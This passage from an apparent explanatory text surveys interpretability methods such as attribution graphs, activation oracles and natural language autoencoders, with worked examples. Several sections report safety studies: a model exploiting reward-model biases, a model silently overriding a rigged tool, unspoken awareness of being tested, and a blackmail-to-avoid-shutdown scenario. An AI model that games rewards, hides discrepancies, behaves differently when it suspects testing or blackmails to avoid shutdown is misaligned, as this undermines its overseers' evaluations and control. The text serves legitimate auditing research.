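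Changing the answer rarely required the whole group. On the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, the group contained two subsets that shared no neurons, either of which could change the answer on its own. This happened mostly when the model was already unsure, though Yavuz set the threshold for "unsure" after seeing some of the results. An investigator who found one of these subsets would have correctly identified neurons that could change the answer, but could miss another subset that worked just as well.

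Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities and picked out the 12 neurons whose removal hurt the right answer most. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for that answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had practically no effect. Replacing the original 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed nothing, because their activity was nearly the same on every question. They therefore could not have identified the right city, and supplied some steady signal that the model needed for all ten questions. Labeling them capital-city neurons, as the usual standard would allow, would be a mistake. Comparison with random neurons, which was also the control in Cammarata's experiment, does not catch this kind of error. Yavuz did not test Cammarata's 18 neurons and doesn't claim to have refuted him.

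Cammarata has promised a technical companion paper covering the larger models, including Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. Outsiders need to see how the audit chose its sample, its rule for what counts as one job, and the labels with their scores on new text to tell how many of the 90% would pass a stricter test.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that finds neurons that work together without being told which behaviour to look for. It found thousands of groups in Llama-3.1-8B, for things such as grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, which were not picked by hand, a group of at most 128 neurons within a single layer was both necessary and sufficient for what the model did. For the other prompts, a reader would have to follow the computation across more neurons or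 more layers.

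## Tracing how the parts combine to produce one answer

Suppose the labels are good, and a researcher runs a loan application through the model. In the systems Anthropic has built for this work, between about 90 and 235 features are active on each token, so a 400-token application produces a list with tens of thousands of entries. Some stand for the applicant's income, some for her address, and many for routine facts such as "this is a form". The list alone doesn't explain the model's recommendation, because a feature can be active without affecting it.

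Removing the features one at a time to see whether the recommendation changes would take tens of thousands of runs for one applicant, and it would miss features that matter only in combination. An attribution graph estimates every feature's contribution at once. It is a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on one prompt. Anthropic published the best-known version in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

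### Building the graph

The neurons are the main obstacle to this tracing. If a neuron receives 3 from one feature and −4 from another, it outputs zero because the sum is negative, and there is no good way to say how much each feature contributed to that zero. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem by training a replacement for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder.

Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation, a transcoder reads the activation on its way into a layer's neurons and predicts what those neurons will add to it, again using a few features from a long list. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads at one layer but can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and all later ones:

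$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell} x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} D^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the activation entering the neurons of layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the neurons. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. As with a sparse autoencoder, training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $D$ to keep both the prediction error and the number of active features low. Anthropic's largest transcoders had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

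A researcher can now run the model with the transcoder's predictions in place of the neurons' real output, which Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. On the 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding tokens the original predicted with at least 80% confidence. An explanation of a model that differs from the original this often would be of little use, so they make two corrections for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns (how much each token takes from each earlier token) to those of the original. They also add back whatever the transcoder failed to predict, as extra items called error nodes, which have no label and no inputs. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

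With attention fixed and the neurons out of the way, contributions simply add up. The contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$c_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly its output feeds into $t$. The total input to $t$ is the sum of the contributions it receives.

Take a simplified graph for a model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The numbers are invented, and each total is 10 so that the shares are easy to read:

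| Item | Contributions it receives |
|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | "say Austin" 6, "Texas" 2, "Dallas" 1, error 1 |
| "say Austin" | "Texas" 5, "say a capital" 4, error 1 |
| "Texas" | "Dallas" 8, error 2 |
| "say a capital" | "capital" 9, error 1 |

"Texas" supplies 0.2 of the output's input directly. It also supplies half of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 0.6 of the output's input, for another 0.3. Its influence is therefore 0.5. By the same reckoning the influence of the word "Dallas" is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, and that of "capital" is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 0.22. The remaining 0.28 goes back to error nodes. If $M$ is the table of shares, the formula for doing this along paths of every length is

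$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

The graph's replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the words of the prompt, which is 0.72 here. Ameisen and colleagues give 0.61 for a representative real graph. The calculation uses the size of each contribution and ignores its sign, though the sign can matter. For example, when the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features connected with Jordan push "basketball" up and "football" down.

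Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows between features, so the next step is to prune the graph by dropping the items and arrows with little influence on the output. Pruning typically cuts the number of items by a factor of ten and reduces how much of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the default cut-off left 55 items and a completeness score of 0.70. The score is roughly the share of input to the important items that the graph accounts for. A more lenient cut-off left 236 items and a score of 0.87.

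A person then sorts the surviving features into groups, called supernodes, because features tend to be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. In the acronym prompt, three features responded to different forms of the word "digital", and the researchers grouped them because all that mattered there was that the word starts with D. They tried several automatic grouping methods, but none was good enough. Grouping therefore depends on judgement, and someone who already has an explanation in mind can group the features to fit it. To guard against this, Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before they measured the results of any intervention.

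### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The output alone doesn't show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or saw a similar sentence in training and memorised the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph. Features for "Dallas" feed features for "Texas". Features for "capital" feed a group that promotes the names of capitals, and this group and the "Texas" features together feed features that promote "Austin". Other connections run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

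These findings describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them in the original model by pushing each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and the features that depend on it but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

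They then ran a second prompt, identical except that it mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, and identified the features for "California". When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The explanation that the model answered "Austin" because Dallas is in Texas does well on the three demands on a reason. It names a consideration that a person can understand and weigh. The model represented that consideration, since the "Texas" features were active although the word does not occur in the prompt. The consideration also affected the answer, since replacing the "Texas" features with California's produced the capital of California. This swap is better evidence than simply removing the features, a test that Yavuz's capital-city neurons would have passed. Those neurons supplied only a steady signal, and if the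 "Texas" features had done the same, the swap would not have produced California's capital.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Pushing features to negative values is a stronger intervention than removing them, so the experiment does not quite show what the model would have answered without "Texas". "Texas" is also only part of the reason for the answer, because there is a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". The swap shows that the route through "Texas" was strong enough to override the direct route when the researchers intervened on it, but not how much each route contributed to the original answer.

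This situation is common. Lindsey and colleagues report that almost every prompt they investigated had several routes running in parallel. One case, similar to the bank clerk's, involved a model trained to score well with automatic judges, including by exploiting their known biases. One such bias favours chocolate in recipes, even where it does not belong. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model said "Chocolate". The features for the judges' biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, which training had apparently connected directly to chocolate, contributed more. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". Ranking the causes by size would have put the bias features near the bottom, even though the answer depended on them.

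The method can also reveal factors in a model's answer that nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot do. Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line had begun, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to pick a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit" on the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Suppressing it at any other token had no effect. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because the model did not always plan.

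### What the graph leaves out

The method's most serious omission is attention. Because it copies the attention patterns from the original model, it can follow information from one token to another but cannot explain why the model moved that information. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku correctly chose B, and the graph attributes this choice to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because that knowledge acted by directing attention to the right option. They later found three features that respond to correct answers and confirmed by intervention that these mattered, but this took separate work by hand, and part of their account remains a guess. A graph for a model that picks "approve" or "refuse" from a form could also omit the reason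 for the choice.

Error nodes are another gap. Haiku's 30-million-feature transcoder left a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the errors can be concentrated where an auditor wants to look. In one test, a user asked Haiku to write malicious software and disguised the request by scrambling its letters and capitals. Haiku refused, and the graph showed refusal features at the end, but nearly everything on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace the refusal to its cause.

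The graph also shows only active features, but an answer sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which seem to be active by default until features for a familiar name suppress them. An explanation of why the model confidently made something up has to include why these features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, which they could do only because they already suspected what to compare.

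A cross-layer transcoder can differ from the model it replaces by representing in one step what the original does in many. Training encourages this because one feature that writes to many layers is penalised less than a chain of features. On a prompt about the capitals of Croatia and Denmark, transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the seven into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

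Interventions reduce this worry. The real model did output "Sacramento", and the prediction would probably have failed if the graph had badly misdescribed the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the Dallas case as the best standard available because the test is separate from the explanation and could have refuted it. But they point out that the test only reduces the problem, since the features the researchers manipulated still belong to the transcoder. They compare the replacement model to a laboratory organism, which biologists use to draw conclusions about another species by assuming the two are alike.

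Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph's predictions by removing features one at a time and comparing the effect on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but far from exact. One layer after an intervention, the replacement model and the original changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew with each later layer. They held attention fixed in these tests too, so effects that work by redirecting attention remain untested.

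Arithmetic makes the limits easy to see, because the right answer to each prediction is known. For 36 + 59, the graph has one route that computes the final digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku output 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but Haiku output 91. The tens digit stayed the same, which is consistent with separate routes, but the predicted final digit was wrong.

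Each graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces" in a joint review by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds in general. Other researchers studied many sums together and found evidence that models place numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Transcoders break that shape into separate features for particular combinations of digits, so the helix is not visible in the graph. A graph therefore explains one case at best, and an auditor who wants to understand the whole model would need many more graphs or another method.

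### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this is hard to quantify, and the estimate depends on their own judgement of what is satisfying. Their published examples are all successful cases, and even in those they say they captured only a small fraction of what the model did.

A success rate of a quarter is respectable for scientists, who can choose another prompt when one fails. It is much less useful to someone who has to explain a particular decision, such as the loan applicant's, and cannot switch to a case that gives a clearer graph. The rate may also be lower for her case, because the prompts in the papers are mostly a sentence or two long and longer prompts produce larger graphs. Lindsey and colleagues think the method would quite likely miss the computation that matters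 in a safety audit, so finding nothing wrong should make one only slightly more confident that the model is safe.

Others have been able to check the basic results. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released a version of the method for open models, with a viewer on Neuronpedia, where users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint review. In Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model from Google, the graph for a similar Dallas prompt again contained "Texas" features followed by "say Austin" features, along with shortcuts. The review also reports that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important routes.

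### Circuits made of plain neurons

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and much of the doubt about the graphs comes from them. An alternative is to build the graph from the model's own neurons. Both the joint review and Ameisen et al. allow for this, but Ameisen et al. found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on their measures of readability and completeness.

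Transluce's finding that neurons are as sparse as SAE features suggests the opposite. Arora and colleagues found that around a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They also repeated the task of naming the capital of the state a given city is in, and found small sets of neurons for steps such as mapping the city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

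Part of the disagreement may come from how each team picked its neurons. Ameisen and colleagues kept the neurons whose activity exceeded a cut-off, so they would keep a very active neuron even if it had no effect on the answer. The Transluce method keeps the neurons that contribute most to the answer. *ADAG* (2026) uses that method as the first stage of an automatic pipeline. It adds up the scores of the model's most likely next tokens, then works backwards from the total to calculate each neuron's contribution, treating the neurons' nonlinear steps as fixed. It keeps the neurons whose contribution exceeds a threshold, groups them by their patterns of contributions, and has a language model describe each group.

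A graph like this needs no replacement model, so its neurons are parts of the network that produced the answer. But freezing nonlinear steps still makes the contributions approximate, and the labels are reliable only to the extent that each neuron represents a single concept. Cammarata and Nanda disagree about how far that is true.

### Agents that read graphs

An expert usually needs hours to turn even a pruned graph into a finding, and researchers have begun to hand that work to language models. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) built a system of several cooperating agents that answers plain-English questions, such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?", by moving through an attribution graph from one feature to the next. They tested it on three tasks meant to stand in for safety work, including detecting when a probe relies on irrelevant features and bringing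 out knowledge that a model was hiding. They presented the system at two workshops of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference.

An agent of this kind speeds up reading the graph but cannot repair it. If an error node or a fixed attention pattern hides the reason for a refusal, the agent cannot find that reason, though it may still write a fluent answer.

A more modest approach automates only the grouping. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* runs a set of prompts that vary one concept at a time and groups features that respond in the same way. On two graphs about capital cities, the simplified versions had an average replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness score of 0.83, and they scored better than clustering by geometry on measures of readability. Two graphs are a very small test, and questions about capitals are the best-studied case.

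*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) provides a broader test, with 84 small circuits. The agent receives examples of a model's inputs and outputs along with the parts of the network that do the task. It has to assign each part one of five roles, describe what the part does, and then explain what the whole circuit is for. These circuits are much smaller than those in a real audit. They have 1.94 parts on average and never more than 10, whereas a pruned attribution graph often has hundreds. Of the 163 parts, 72 are "mappers", so an agent that always gave that answer would be right 44% of the time.

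### Training models to have readable circuits

All these methods try to untangle a model that has already been trained. Researchers can also train a model to be less tangled from the start, an approach that *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), classes as interpretability by design. OpenAI researchers did this in "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (November 2025). They trained language models while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task did not require.

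One task was to close quoted text in a Python program with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detects quotation marks of either type and another distinguishes single from double. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark. Unlike Anthropic's graphs, this explanation covers where the model attended and why. Because the circuit consists of the model's own parts, there is also no need to check whether a stand-in matches the model.

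At a given size, sparser models have circuits that are easier to read, but they perform worse. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but the OpenAI team found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a small fraction of the number in Llama-3.1-8B. The team reported only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, so for now a bank that wanted a loan model with readable circuits would have to replace its existing model with a far less capable one.

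## Turning an activation directly into sentences

An attribution graph is a diagram, so an expert has to turn it into a statement that a loan applicant could read. Other methods skip the list of features and the diagram and convert an activation directly into words. The simplest return a ranked list of words, and the most elaborate return several paragraphs.

### From a list of words to an answer

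The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. A model gets its scores for the vocabulary by multiplying its last activation by a table of numbers, $W_U$. The logit lens applies this final step to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist:

$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

Here norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens. Researchers have used this method on two-step questions, like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, to find the unstated middle step, Texas. But the method assumes that a concept has the same direction at every layer. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, this assumption is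 reasonable in the last few layers, but the readings get worse in earlier layers.

A language model can give a fuller answer. A researcher can put an activation into a prompt in place of a token and ask the model what it means. Untrained models do this poorly, so researchers train them for it, and call a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations an activation oracle. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for four models. A question to one of them might read "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first two question marks are placeholders for two activations. After its second layer, the oracle adds each activation $v$ to its own activation $h$ at the matching placeholder:

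$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added activation the same length as $h$, so the oracle can take activations of any size.

Training an oracle requires questions whose answers the researchers already know. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. In some, a hidden instruction had told an assistant how to behave, and the oracle had to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations alone. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it was reading. This last kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they want from any text.

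Karvonen and colleagues tested whether their oracle could recover information that was not in the text, since anyone can read the prompt. They took 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each trained to drop hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from a retrained model, but it named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best rival method that used the model's internal activity. In another test, researchers trained models on facts about invented people, gave the models only a person's name, and asked the oracles for that person's favourite food or sport. The oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained oracles. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

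These results show that activations hold readable information beyond the text, but the oracle doesn't indicate which 21% of its answers are correct, and an auditor would need to know that. It wasn't trained to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little evidence.

An oracle's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings moved scores by about 10% in either direction. One pair was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second suggests an answer, and an oracle can answer yes without using the activation. On one query about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle gave an unrelated, made-up rationale about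 memorable brand names. The researchers had trained these oracles on one narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse. But Karvonen and colleagues, who had a much broader training set, also wrote two wordings for each secret-keeping task and reported the better one, which they chose on separate prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell which wording is better.

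*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce such errors by having a model first write out what an activation contains without seeing any question, so the question cannot suggest the answer. A harder problem for every oracle is that nobody has a set of known answers to questions like "why did the model refuse this applicant?" Researchers have to train oracles on easier questions and hope that the skill carries over.

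### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a way to train a model to read activations without known answers. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts: a verbalizer, which turns an activation into a written description, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of its information.

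Both models begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation, with a rescaled copy of the activation replacing one placeholder token. It then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and reads the description inside a second fixed prompt. Šekrst and Geld point out that the activation at the end of this prompt is the state of a model that has just read a description, not the state being described. A learned multiplication and a learned addition then convert this final activation into an estimate of the original one.

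Training tries to make the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is a description that the verbalizer $AV$ writes for it, and $AR(z)$ is what the reconstructor makes of that description. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

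$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error of a baseline that returns the average activation $\bar{h}$ regardless of the description. If the baseline's error were 0.5 and the trained reconstructor's were 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Training from plain copies was unstable. The verbalizer had never been given an activation from deep in the network in place of a token, and it wrote nonsense. So the researchers gave both models a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. Then they had Claude Opus 4.5 read each passage and list the most important features that a language model would use to predict what came next. For a passage on Korean history that broke off in the middle of the word "Joseon", its list included the need to complete the name and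 the passage's formal chronicle style. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this warm start, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

Opus 4.5 had no access to the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what a model might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions are leading and introduce biases they have not measured. The finished verbalizers still write in the style of those summaries, so readers should be careful about treating a description's insightful tone as evidence.

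The next stage drops the summaries and trains on the reconstruction error alone. The reconstructor is trained in the ordinary way, by adjusting its parameters to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the real one. The verbalizer is harder to train because it samples its words one at a time, and a small change to its parameters doesn't shift the text smoothly. Its training therefore uses reinforcement learning, with minus the error as the reward. Suppose the verbalizer writes two descriptions of the activation from the Korean passage. The reconstructor's error is 0.2 with "a formal chronicle of the Joseon court" and 0.35 with "a text about history" (the numbers are invented). Training makes descriptions like the first more likely and those like the second less likely.

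The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. For the three Claude models evaluated in most detail, each NLA takes activations from a single layer, two-thirds of the way through the network.

### Keeping the descriptions readable

The reward doesn't measure whether a person can understand the description. The two models could have developed a private code, and in early experiments without the warm start, some runs began producing garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty during reinforcement learning prevent this. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

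The researchers checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly each time, as it should if the reconstructor uses the ordinary meaning of the text. But the writing got steadily worse during training, and they expect enough further training would produce a code.

The verbalizer could also copy the prompt instead of describing the activation. It does sometimes quote sentences word for word, but it can't copy everything, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

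An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, and nobody knows what that part contains. A description that identifies an activation can still leave out what a reader wants to know about it. Chalnev independently built a similar pair of models. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. NLA descriptions also contain confabulations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for recurring themes and put less trust in single claims.

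### Changing a rhyme by editing a sentence

Earlier Anthropic work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks the rhyme "rabbit" before it starts the second line of a couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same first line, which ends in "grab it". The verbalizer's description of the line break that follows gave "rabbit" as the likely ending of a comic verse and also mentioned "habit".

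They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two rebuilt activations, $\Delta$, gave a direction from rabbit to mouse. They added it to the model's real activation at the line break and nowhere else:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

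With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some lines made little sense, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The failures may have happened because the NLA reads the wrong layer for this plan. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 wrote its usual line. In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier work had located the plan. So an auditor who finds nothing with an NLA may have looked at the wrong layer.

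The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might only have made that word more likely. Another experiment rules this out for a different behaviour. The system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description of one token to say that even numbers were penalised, and the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a push in a random direction. However, the behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

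### The Russian replies

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language for no visible reason. In one of these conversations, the NLA descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker from early on. The prompt's mention of vodka probably wasn't the trigger, because the references to Russian began before that word and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

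The researchers examined five such conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions named the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, and they rarely mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was unlikely to be naming languages at random. The model seemed fixated on the user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that this came from training examples whose prompts had been translated into English while the answers stayed in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples like that.

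The NLA supplied the idea. A list of yes-or-no questions would probably not have included "does the model believe that this English speaker is really Russian?" The other evidence came from outside the NLA, which is important because the verbalizer is a full language model and could draw its own conclusions from an activation. If it had read "vodka" and inferred "Russian" itself, the description would have reflected the verbalizer's reasoning and not the model's. Finding the faulty data makes the explanation convincing, though retraining the model without that data would be the strongest test.

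Attribution graphs can also provide the outside evidence. In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed this by showing features for "ends in 91" active on the original question. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A reader who saw only the description at that token might well have concluded that the model had planned to deceive.

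### Measuring unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and an auditor can count those cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected a test but did not write it down.

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 tokens at random from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and generated a description for each token. Another model judged whether any of the descriptions referred to a test or benchmark, and marked the transcript as aware if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

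They applied this to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. On ten of them, the method marked more than 5% of transcripts as showing awareness of being tested, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% on ordinary Claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using its coding tool, the method marked two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

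Nobody can directly observe whether the model represented a test, so the researchers checked whether the measured rate changed as expected. They steered the model towards or away from "this is a test" on six evaluations, and the rate rose or fell accordingly on all six. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

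The rates are best used for comparisons. A rate of 20% does not mean the model thought a test was 20% likely, or that it recognised exactly one test in five. The 50-token rule alone can make the rate too high or too low. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts with no suspicion would count as aware. If a real suspicion showed up at 1% of a transcript's tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60% of the time.

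Similarly, on a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model stated in its response. This was partly because the statement took up only a small part of a long response. But even at the tokens next to the statement, the descriptions did not mention a test, and the researchers do not know why.

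The measurement also shows only that a representation is present. Opus 4.6 may represent "this is SWE-bench" and still solve the problem exactly as it would have otherwise. Finding out whether the representation changes the model's behaviour requires removing it and running the test again.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Anthropic's workspace paper describes an experiment of that kind, using a better version of the logit lens. The Jacobian lens takes account of the layers that the logit lens skips. For each layer $\ell$, it measures how a small change to an activation changes the final activations at that token and all later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

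$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Here $t$ is the token whose activation changes and $t'$ is that token or a later one. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged. Averaging picks out words that the activation would make the model more likely to say across many contexts, including words that it won't say in this one. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, the averaged lens showed "orange" although the model wrote only the sentence.

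The lens also allows a swap like the one from Texas to California. Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens showed "spider" along the way. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the paper, reports that replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed the answers to four different questions, to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The paper compares these patterns to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the human brain, a small shared store that many processes can read from. Whether or not that comparison holds, the swaps are useful for explanation because they show that the words on the list affected the answers.

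The researchers applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. Early in the prompt, before the model had written anything, the list already included "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 normally never resorts to blackmail in this scenario, but it sometimes did when the researchers switched off the patterns for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words. This is better evidence than a detection rate that the model's suspicion affected its behaviour. But it comes from one contrived scenario, and switching off these patterns might also disturb other things the model uses them for.

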